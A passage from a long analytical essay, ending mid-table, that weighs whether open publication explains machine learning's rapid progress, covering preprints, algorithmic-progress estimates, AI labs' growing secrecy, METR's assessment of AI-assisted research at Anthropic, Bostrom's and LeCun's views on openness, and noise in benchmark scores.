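In *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, Nuvolari (2004) presents Cornwall as a leading example of collective invention, the economist Robert Allen's term for competing firms sharing technical knowledge. He argues that such sharing was a crucial source of innovation in early industrialization and that historians have paid too much attention to patents. In *Open source software development*, he treats open-source software as another case of collective invention.

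Cornwall shows that rival firms can share their methods for decades and still keep improving. It is the weakest of the cases as evidence about cause and effect, because other things changed at about the same time. The expiry of Watt's patent freed engineers to experiment, and high-pressure steam gave them a better principle to work with. There was no comparable region without the reports, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to them.

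The mine owners also had an unusual reason to share, since they earned their money from copper and tin and a neighbour's better engine did them little harm. A technology company that releases a model for free because its profits come from something else is in a similar position. A company that sells access to its models is more like Watt or another engine maker, whose income came from the engines themselves.

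### What carries over to machine learning

The benefit of reuse should carry over well to machine learning, at least to work on benchmarks. As in the programming contest, everything is in code, an automatic score shows what is better, and anyone can copy the leader within minutes. AI agents in the speedrun also got much further when they could build on public entries. The benefit should be smaller when an experiment costs millions of dollars, because researchers who can read the code still have to pay for the computers to run it.

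In machine learning, the closest parallels to Celera's genes and DuPont's mice are datasets and model weights, which many people can use for different purposes. Celera published its data, and the mice were described in journals, but restrictions still discouraged people from building on them. Both cases suggest that licence terms matter as well as release. A laboratory that releases weights but restricts their use should expect to discourage some follow-on work too.

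The finding that sharing can reduce effort is the hardest to apply to machine learning, because the effect depends on why people do the work. Academics kept making new mice when access became easier, and Cornish engineers kept improving their engines. Contestants who had to split a cash prize did less, and Celera may have needed the prospect of selling data to start. In machine learning, a doctoral student who posts a preprint gains a reputation and loses little, while a company that spends heavily on a training run may need to withhold something to recover the cost. Early sharing could therefore increase innovation among academics and reduce it among the companies with the largest budgets.

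The effect of open publication on the range of ideas probably depends on what people share. Public leaderboards with public code should concentrate researchers on the leading method, as in the contest. Open weights and datasets should spread them across more questions, as with the mice. A field that releases both could end up with many applications of a few basic designs.

### When early sharing helps and when it hurts

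A policy summary of Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment recommends intermediate disclosure when an effective solution is already known, and final disclosure when none is known.

Suppose ten groups work on a problem, and each group that tries an unfamiliar approach has a 5% chance a year of finding one that beats the current best. If all ten explore, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

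1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

and the average wait is about two and a half years. Now suppose that early sharing draws eight of the groups into refining the current best. With only two groups still exploring, the chance falls to

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

and the average wait rises to about ten years.

Whether this is a net loss for the field depends on what the other eight groups achieve in the meantime. If the current approach can still improve a great deal, as it could in the programming contest and the early speedrun, eight groups that share every gain may do more good than a new approach would have. If the current approach is close to its limit, most of their work is wasted, and the field would have done better if fewer of them had seen the leaderboard.

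These numbers are based on the assumption that groups use what they see only to copy it. Groups could also use it to avoid dead ends, which would raise each explorer's chance above 5%, but that requires researchers to publish what failed, and in machine learning they rarely do. The contestants could see every weak program as well as every strong one, and the information still led them to converge.

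Most current research on language models improves an approach that already works, so early sharing should help with that research but is less likely to help anyone find a replacement. However, a field seldom knows whether to improve its current approach or replace it. Translation researchers could not tell while statistical methods still outscored neural networks.

The mixed group in Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, which worked in secrecy for a week and then shared its work for a week, suggests a compromise. It tried 25 approaches, almost as many as the final-disclosure group, and its best program scored 83 against that group's 71. There was one contest of each kind, so the comparison is only a hint. Preprints work in much the same way, because a research group follows its own idea in private for some weeks or months and then releases everything at once. If the hint is right, preprints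 may protect the variety of ideas better than sharing every experiment while it is running, though the methods everyone already uses may improve more slowly.

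## Other reasons why machine learning moves faster than slower-publishing fields

Access to other people's work helped in most of the experiments and historical cases, but this does not establish premise 4, that openness explains why machine learning moves faster than slower-publishing fields. Machine learning also has cheap experiments, fast-growing budgets and results that a computer can score, and any of these might explain its lead.

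### Five rival causes

If openness were the main cause of machine learning's speed, the fields that share research earliest and most fully would also move fastest. We would expect a different pattern for each of the other possible causes.

| Rival cause | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power and money | Progress follows budgets, in open and closed laboratories alike |
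| Experiments that run in hours | Fields with slow experiments stay slow however early they share |
| Products that anyone can copy at no cost | New products spread quickly even when their makers keep the code secret |
| Goals with an automatic score | Rivals who hide their methods still improve quickly, and open fields without a score do not |
| Few legal or ethical delays | Work moves fast until it needs a permit or a trial on people, then slows down |

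The prediction about copying is largely right, but free copying explains fast adoption better than it explains fast research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without its code or weights. It dominated public discussion of AI almost immediately, but rivals could not learn how it worked by using it.

Most of the wait for the COVID-19 vaccines, Donoho's example of fast science, came after the design stage, which fits the prediction about legal and ethical delays. A machine learning researcher needs no permit to change a learning rate, so early sharing removes a larger part of the total delay in machine learning.

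### Fields that share early and wait for data

High-energy physics is a good test of what early papers can do on their own. Its researchers mailed each other printed drafts long before arXiv opened in 1991. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (Aman, 2013) matched the articles in three leading journals with their preprints. In the *Journal of High Energy Physics*, 95% of articles from 1997 to 2012 had appeared on arXiv first. Of the preprints the journal published up to 2010, 69.5% were first cited before the journal version came out.

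The figure was almost the same at *Physical Review D* (69.1%) and higher at *Nuclear Physics B* (83.7%), where publication took longer and left more time for early citations. Physicists do not wait for a journal to accept a result before they build on it.

Particle physicists have to wait for experiments. In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reported slightly more pairs of photons at one energy than known physics could explain, a possible sign of a new particle. According to *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"* (2021), the hint led to about 500 publications. The excess disappeared when the teams analysed more data, which they presented in August 2016.

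Theorists had written about two papers a day for nearly eight months, but none of those papers could make the deciding measurement happen sooner. At its average rate, the NanoGPT speedrun would have produced about 27 records in that time, each one tested.

*A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* (Backović, 2016) examines nine such waves of preprints in particle physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to have detected particles travelling faster than light, and an error was found about 190 days later. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced a signal from the early universe, and it took about 320 days to confirm that they had underestimated the effect of cosmic dust. Early sharing led to more papers in these cases, but the rate of improvement depended on the instruments.

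Economists also read each other's working papers long before publication. But an economist studying how a higher minimum wage affects jobs usually has to wait for a government to raise it, and no automatic score can show which of two studies is better. Neither economics nor physics has the full set of practices Donoho describes, since both mostly lack a common challenge. The two fields are therefore evidence against the simple claim that early papers make a field fast, but much weaker evidence against Donoho's theory.

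Even fields that share arXiv move at different speeds. Okamura (2021), in *Scientometric engineering*, analysed citations to nearly 1.6 million arXiv papers and found that computer science papers stood out for how quickly they gathered citations and went out of date. Mathematicians seem to rely on arXiv almost as heavily as computer scientists. By early 2020, 69% of mathematics papers and 77% of computer science papers there lacked a publisher-assigned identifier. Yet references in at least one branch of mathematics have been getting older. The rapid growth of computer science could explain some of this contrast, but access to preprints cannot, because both fields have it.

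### Fast progress with secret methods

For decades, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. That is roughly a 32-fold gain per decade, and the companies achieved it while keeping their manufacturing details secret. Their experiments were also expensive, since a new factory costs billions of dollars, but the companies had money, paying customers and a clear numerical target.

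Chip companies were only partly secretive. They took out patents, spoke at conferences and bought machines from the same suppliers, so some knowledge passed between them. Donoho adds that elegant ideas from outside the industry, such as the fast Fourier transform, a quick method of analysing signals, created much of the demand for faster chips. He argues that without such ideas there would have been no eager customers, and investment would have stopped. Chips are therefore good evidence that an industry can improve quickly while keeping its core methods secret, but weak evidence that it could do so if everyone else kept secrets too.

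A case from software is closer to machine learning. Linear programming is the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to assign crews to flights. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, cite a review by Bixby, which compared successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial program for such problems. It became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so the program's speed doubled every

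84 months / 10 ≈ 8.4 months

which happens to be the rate Ho and his co-authors estimate for language models. CPLEX was a commercial product with private source code. Its developers could test a change quickly, and the running time gave them an automatic score. They could also read published mathematics, so they still benefited from open research, but their rivals could not build on their code.

CPLEX may also have benefited from being new, because early improvements are easier to find. Another study that Ho and colleagues cite compared linear programming software from around 2001 with software from 2020 and found only a ninefold gain from better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026) makes the same point about AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, noting that researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Machine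 learning may move faster than older fields partly because researchers have had less time to use up its easy ideas.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have long wanted to predict that shape from the order of the molecules. Since 1994, research groups have tested their prediction methods about every two years in a contest called CASP. Donoho says the contest has "rigorously" followed all three of his practices and has gradually improved predictions.

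The sudden advance came from a newcomer, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Its program AlphaFold won the contest in 2018 and won again by a very large margin in 2020. Donoho attributes this success to "overwhelming computational resources". That explanation is awkward for him because, if the contest already had shared data, shared code and a common score, then those practices alone produced about two decades of gradual gains, and something else produced the jump.

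Besides computing power, DeepMind brought deep learning methods that had matured elsewhere, largely in published research. It trained AlphaFold on structures that biologists had measured, often over months or years, and placed in a public archive that no company could have recreated quickly. Openness seems to have been necessary here, but it was in place long before the computing power and deep learning methods were available.

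### Separating better methods from more computing power

A new language model may beat an old one because its developers had better ideas or because they used more computers. To separate the two, researchers compare how much computation different models needed to reach the same performance. A reduction in that amount is algorithmic progress. If a model from 2020 matches one from 2018 with an eighth of the computation, the amount needed has halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months.

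Such neat pairs are rare, so Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to a set of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, it predicts a model's loss as

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Larger models and more text both reduce the loss. To include better methods, the team multiplied N and D by factors that grow every year, as if each new idea made the model larger and the text longer. They then looked for the growth rates that best fitted the data. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding the two rates gives the overall rate of algorithmic progress.

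By this estimate, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over about nine years the gain comes to roughly 22,000-fold. Meanwhile, the computation that developers actually used grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, growth in computation accounts for

log(1,000,000) / log(1,000,000 × 22,000) ≈ 58%

of the combined increase. A separate calculation in the same paper attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and only 5–40% to better algorithms.

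These historical estimates are rough. No comparison in the data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. New methods and bigger budgets also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate.

More recent estimates of algorithmic progress still disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year, while the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate at the top of the range for algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses a more direct method, identifying models that match earlier ones with less computation, but it has too few models to tell whether the gains depend on scale. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

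Donoho anticipated the objection that spending explains the progress. He calls the strategy of using ever more computers "brutal scaling" and accepts that it worked, though he attributes this to "amazing luck". In 2023 he predicted that it was unlikely to work as well again, because costs could not rise another hundredfold. Computation that grows fivefold a year increases a hundredfold in just under three years. Costs grow more slowly than computation because chips improve, and his forecast was for a decade, but there is little sign of a stall so far.

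### A few large innovations

Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain from better methods, but their approach could not reliably divide it among particular innovations. To find the sources of the gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss.

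Most components made little difference, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from an older basic design, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined change produced only a 7.9-fold one.

The large gains came from changes that become more valuable as models grow. The main one was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, which processes many pieces at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 computing budgets, with the following result.

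| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Saving in computation | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is well below 22,000, but Ho and colleagues measured from 2014 rather than 2012, so yearly rates are a fairer comparison. The yearly rate is about 2.1-fold for Gundlach's team and 2.8-fold for Ho's. Better data, which the experiments did not test, may explain some of the difference.

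The 352-fold figure is much less certain than it looks. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget was many thousands of times larger than such a model needs, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the result. The two large innovations still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the two designs' trends by 25% in either direction.

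If the trend is right, growth in spending accounts for some of what looks like a steady flow of ideas. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as budgets rise, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same improved transformer. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer does not rise.

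### What this means for many small shared steps

These findings weigh against the theory that machine learning advances through many small improvements that researchers pass to each other. The small changes in the table account for about an eighth of the gain. Both large changes appeared in finished papers, from Google in 2017 and DeepMind in 2022. Other laboratories would probably have lost far more if Google had kept the transformer secret than if everyone had published their minor adjustments a year late. Openness about a few important ideas may matter more than sharing every experiment in progress.

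Small shared experiments may be a poor way to find methods whose advantage grows with scale. Such a method can look ordinary or worse on a small model, and would then lose on any leaderboard that most people can afford to enter. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may need a lot of computing power just to recognize a major innovation.

However, Google's researchers built the transformer partly from components that other groups had published, including earlier forms of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate one word to another. When an experiment compares whole designs, the gain it measures for the final design includes the contributions of those earlier components. The measure also leaves out some useful small changes, such as those that make training more stable and those, like Flash Attention, that save time without reducing the amount of computation.

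The speedrun's gains are another reason for caution. They came mostly from small changes and together far exceed the 2.6-fold gain in the table, though they may not all carry over to larger models.

### Cause, multiplier or result

A rough calculation limits how much openness could explain. Suppose computation grows fivefold a year and better methods add threefold, a value within the current range. Together they give a 15-fold yearly gain. Now suppose that secrecy halved the rate of algorithmic progress, so that methods improved by √3 ≈ 1.7-fold a year instead. The combined gain would be about 8.7-fold, and

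log(8.7) / log(15) ≈ 80%

so the field would still move at four-fifths of its present speed. With no algorithmic progress at all, it would move at about three-fifths.

Spending on computation depends partly on ideas. Investors paid for larger models partly because they came to believe, from published results since AlexNet, that larger models would work. If openness attracted the money, it is partly responsible for the growth in computation too. This effect is hard to estimate but could be large.

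Openness alone does not seem to make a field fast. Physicists and economists share papers early and still wait years for evidence, while the optimization solver CPLEX improved as fast as language models even though its code was private. Openness helps more when experiments are quick, because the publication delay it removes is then a larger share of the research cycle.

Machine learning researchers also share their work partly because their experiments are quick. A researcher whose experiment takes a day loses little if a rival copies it, but risks losing credit by waiting, since someone else may run the same test tomorrow. Sharing is also easier when the whole experiment is a file, whereas a biologist who wants to share a mouse has to breed and ship it. These differences explain the sharing of code better than the sharing of papers, because physicists developed a preprint culture even though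 some of their experiments are among the slowest in science.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Machine learning would probably have moved faster than most slower-publishing fields even with ordinary journal delays, because it would still have had advantages in its experiments, scores and budgets. Openness probably widened the lead, mainly by spreading a few major ideas quickly and by letting many groups run cheap experiments from the same starting point.

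## What happened when leading laboratories published less

Leading AI laboratories publish much less about their methods than they did in 2018. This change allows a second test of premise 4. If openness were the main reason machine learning has advanced quickly, progress should have slowed as these laboratories published less.

### From GPT-2 to the end of 2026

OpenAI took an early step toward publishing less in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications*. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

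OpenAI said it withheld the full GPT-2 model for safety, fearing that people would use it to produce spam, fake news and abuse on a large scale. It knew that some groups could rebuild the model, but hoped to gain time for a discussion of the risks. In May it released a medium-sized version and gave the larger ones to selected partners, and in November it released the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that this staged release left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. The day after the announcement, a writer at fast.ai, which teaches deep learning, set out a case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019).

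OpenAI expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing further. It also thought the ideas behind GPT-2 were so basic to the field that nobody could control research on them "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". This view is close to premise 4, and later events have tested it.

By March 2023 OpenAI was also giving a commercial reason for withholding details. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer trained to predict text and then trained further with human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used, how the dataset was built and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

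Google DeepMind's reported reasons for publishing less were mainly commercial. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher from the story who could not imagine the company "putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former staff, DeepMind also held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and other work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

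Six months is slightly longer than a bioRxiv preprint typically takes to reach a journal, so these machine learning papers no longer reach readers sooner than the work of biologists who publish only in journals.

In a 2026 count, John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, and his team searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of a billion dollars. 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that more than half had never led a paper or preprint. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The count understates what companies disclose because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many use instead of papers. It also doesn't measure how much publication has declined.

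The same article gives a commercial explanation. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but AI companies usually gain little by disclosing an advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out that nobody paid Google for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they worry about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Safety now matters most in decisions about releasing models. Employees at both companies fear that some unreleased models are too dangerous to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). But a laboratory can withhold a model and still publish its training method, or release a model and keep the method secret.

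The reasons laboratories gave for publishing less shifted from safety in 2019 to a mixture of safety and competition in 2023, and have been mostly competition since. These statements are imperfect evidence of motive, because a laboratory looks better citing safety than profit.

### The pace at Anthropic and elsewhere

The best evidence on progress inside a closed laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

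METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving its models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates.

| Models and analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
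| Anthropic's models, under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

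Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make METR's conclusion harder to check. They also suggest that Anthropic expects rivals would improve faster if they had this information, although a company also has commercial reasons to protect even small advantages.

Secrecy has not stopped rapid progress. But these figures do not compare an open period with a closed one, because METR's baseline begins a year after the GPT-4 report, when OpenAI was already keeping its main methods secret. A company that stops publishing can also still read everyone else's papers. Its secrecy mostly slows other groups, so its own pace is weak evidence of how much secrecy slows the field.

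The estimate for all developers is more relevant, and it also shows an increase. Even so, the increase could conceal a loss. Suppose secrecy has reduced the field's pace by a fifth, the loss in the earlier calculation in which algorithmic progress halved. Without secrecy, the pace would then have risen to

1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75

times its earlier level. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the figures rule out the strong claim that rapid progress requires leading laboratories to publish, but not the weaker claim that it would have been faster if they had.

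### How closed laboratories kept improving

Closed laboratories can move fast partly because they still use open research. They can read every preprint, run public code and train on public datasets while contributing little themselves. Much of the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun came from such sources. If large laboratories rely on outside ideas even half as much, their own secrecy may not slow them for some time. It should start to slow them once so many leading groups have stopped publishing that there is less worth reading.

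Employees also take ideas with them when they change companies. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, says that people at leading laboratories usually tell him secrecy has no effect, because talent moves so quickly that companies might as well publish. Career data make this plausible. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) describes an analysis of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Within a day of each other in June, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

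Researchers who change employers can tell their new colleagues which experiments failed, something papers seldom report. But people change jobs every few years at most, and they may have to keep their former employer's secrets. Their moves also mostly benefit companies that can afford the salaries, whereas a preprint reaches every university on the same day.

Demis Hassabis, who was running DeepMind at the time, disagreed with the employees. He told Albergotti that the decline in open research was one of the things slowing AI progress, though he did not say by how much. He called the decline "a shame" but understandable under commercial pressure. His view deserves some weight because his own laboratory had restricted publication, so he had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

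Secrecy may encourage people to leave. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data produced the career analysis, notes that DeepMind began to lose its advantage in hiring as it tightened its publication rules. In mid-2023 it hired about twelve people for every one who left, and in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. But many of those who left joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which also keep some of their research secret. Current and former staff mentioned money, morale and DeepMind's shift towards products, and these probably explain more of the change than secrecy does.

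Within a large laboratory, colleagues can also read each other's code, logs and failed runs on the day they appear, if the company allows it. This intermediate disclosure within a closed group can be more complete than anything on arXiv. These groups are growing, with research and engineering staff increasing by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic.

The earlier formula for a chain of experiments, in which an average step takes *e* + *pd* months, shows who loses most when other groups keep their results secret. Suppose experiments take two months and the wait for other groups' results rises from half a month to six months.

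| Share of steps that need an outside result | Average step before | Average step after | Remaining pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 2.05 months | 2.6 months | 79% |
| Half | 2.25 months | 5 months | 45% |

A large company is probably closer to the first row and a small university group closer to the second. If so, the decline in publication has mostly harmed research outside the laboratories whose progress people usually measure.

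AI systems are the newest explanation for the faster pace of innovation. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help this would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI research assistants improve the methods but do not add training computation, so doubling overall progress means improving the methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods, in turn, takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers do not increase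 any faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speedup:

2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Cotra then adjusts for new ideas getting harder to find and estimates roughly tenfold. Anthropic employees informally report about twelvefold. The match is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot show that it did.

Another calculation is based on the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, argues that researchers therefore got more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

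The writer nostalgebraist proposes a rival explanation in a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of frontier AI progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, which may simply have been the same benefit arriving about a year later. Coding agents can hardly explain the first jump, because they were still too weak in 2024.

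If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration shows a major method spreading between closed laboratories after a delay. It is unclear how much of that year was due to secrecy, since a company also needs time to collect suitable training problems and build the software. Growing revenue may also have helped by paying for more computers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. METR's finding on training computation counts against this explanation, but in Cotra's model the computers that run experiments are a separate input.

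### Evidence that could separate the explanations

An evaluator with METR's level of access could list a laboratory's largest improvements and record where each idea came from, much as METR did for the speedrun. Each idea might have come from a published paper, a recent recruit, a colleague's internal report or an AI agent. The evaluator could publish only the share of ideas from each source, which would reveal much less than publishing the methods would.

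Researchers could test the effect of staff movement by checking whether rivals adopt a secret method sooner when one of its developers joins them than when its developers stay where they are. Internal sharing is easier to study when a company divides its staff into teams that aren't allowed to see each other's work. If sharing matters as much as its supporters think, those teams should slow down or repeat each other's experiments.

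If reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration, the pace should level off after a single jump. If AI assistance was the cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and OpenAI and Google should speed up again once their own assistants are as useful as Anthropic's. A laboratory could test the effect of AI assistance sooner by randomly giving some teams older assistants for a few months, though few companies would accept the lost work.

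### Open-weight models and the companies that publish methods

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months, though the gap differs from one closed company to another. Fortune (2026) reported that some open Chinese models were doing better than Google's in August 2026, even though Google's Gemini 3 had beaten all its rivals in late 2025. Google has since rejoined the leaders with Gemini 4, but a rich laboratory with secret methods can evidently fall behind groups that give their models away.

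Comparisons of released models understate the gap, because closed laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. But a group that stays six months behind is improving as fast as the leader, perhaps partly by learning from the leader's products.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies, publish details of their methods as well as their models' weights. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it did not explain the training in enough detail for others to repeat it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, with a paper on how to train such a model using problems whose answers a computer can check. The paper also described two approaches that had not worked. Any laboratory, including the closed ones, could then start from a method that was known to work.

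Moonshot shared its improvements to the Muon optimizer, and its Kimi K2 model combined Muon with a memory-saving design that DeepSeek had published. Although the two companies compete, Moonshot could build on DeepSeek's design without hiring its staff or guessing what it had done. This is the pooling of effort that premise 2 describes, on a far larger scale than the speedrun. Nobody knows how much the same publications helped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which seldom disclose what they borrow.

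### Bostrom's case for caution and the case for openness

Some people object to open publication because they expect it to speed up AI development. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers separately whether openness has this effect and whether faster development is desirable. He wrote the paper when Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly presented their latest research at conferences.

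Bostrom argues that a rule requiring all developers to share their work would spread existing techniques but reduce the profit from inventing new ones. Some incentive to invent would remain, because inventors would have a head start while others copied them, and researchers would still want to impress future employers. Bostrom cannot tell which effect would be larger. If only one laboratory chose to be more open, the loss of incentive would be much smaller, so he thinks that choice would plausibly speed up progress, though he expects the effect to be modest.

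Boudreau and Lakhani's contest fits Bostrom's uncertainty about a general rule, since sharing reduced effort but still produced a better program. Since 2019, individual companies have chosen to publish less. By Bostrom's reasoning, each of these choices probably slowed the field a little, which is compatible with its continued acceleration.

He thinks faster progress would probably do more good than harm in the short and medium term, but in the long term it would leave less time to learn how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He argues that greater openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research, because safety research is likely to be open anyway.

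Bostrom worries more about competition than speed. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of a system is ready. A developer that is a year ahead can build it and remain first, but one that is three months ahead has to choose between building it and keeping its lead. A safety measure that makes the system slower creates the same problem. Bostrom also sees a benefit in close competition, because a small group would find it harder to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself.

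Events since 2017 only partly match this argument. Anthropic may be pulling away from its rivals, if METR's estimates of 1.9 for its models and 1.4 for all developers reflect a real difference. But even with today's secrecy, open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders, so a leader could hardly pause for six months without losing its lead. Withholding research improves safety in the way Bostrom describes only if it creates a lead and the leader uses that lead for safety.

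Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known defender of openness. He argues that AI advances faster when many groups can improve on each other's work, and he considers control by a few companies a greater danger than wide access. When DeepSeek released R1, he pointed out that the company had built on PyTorch and the open-weight Llama models, both from Meta. LeCun and Bostrom agree that openness tends to speed up AI but disagree about whether the world needs more time.

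Writing from inside industrial research, Langford (2020, *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?*) warns that if companies kept all their work proprietary, the field would advance more slowly, outsiders would lack the background to contribute, and researchers would find it harder to change employers. Researchers at the leading laboratories still change jobs readily. His concern about outsiders looks better founded, because the groups that depend most on published work also lose most when it arrives late.

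Anthropic has redacted evidence because publishing it might speed up its rivals, which makes it harder to maintain Donoho's 2023 view that large laboratories were not hiding some special power. Secrecy also makes the safety case harder for outsiders to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had seen a private version of the August risk report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

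## Noise: unreliable results and too many papers

Open publication spreads a laboratory's mistakes along with its good ideas, while a closed laboratory keeps both from other researchers. The resulting noise is the first of the drawbacks to be weighed against the gains under premise 5.

### How a useless change can look like progress

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its score on the same test can vary from run to run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured this variation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), using AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems that developers often use to test mathematical reasoning. Over ten attempts, a small DeepSeek model solved an average of 28.7% of the problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points.

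If two identical copies of this model each take the exam once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

4.8 × √2 ≈ 6.8 points

so the copies will be seven or more points apart about 30% of the time. A researcher who had made a useless change to one copy could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement.

Trying many changes makes the problem worse. Suppose the researcher tests 20 variants, none with any real effect, and reports the best. On average, the highest of 20 random results is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so on this exam the best variant will look about nine points better than the baseline.

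| Useless variants tried | Average lead of the best one, in standard deviations | Apparent gain with one attempt each | Apparent gain with ten attempts each |
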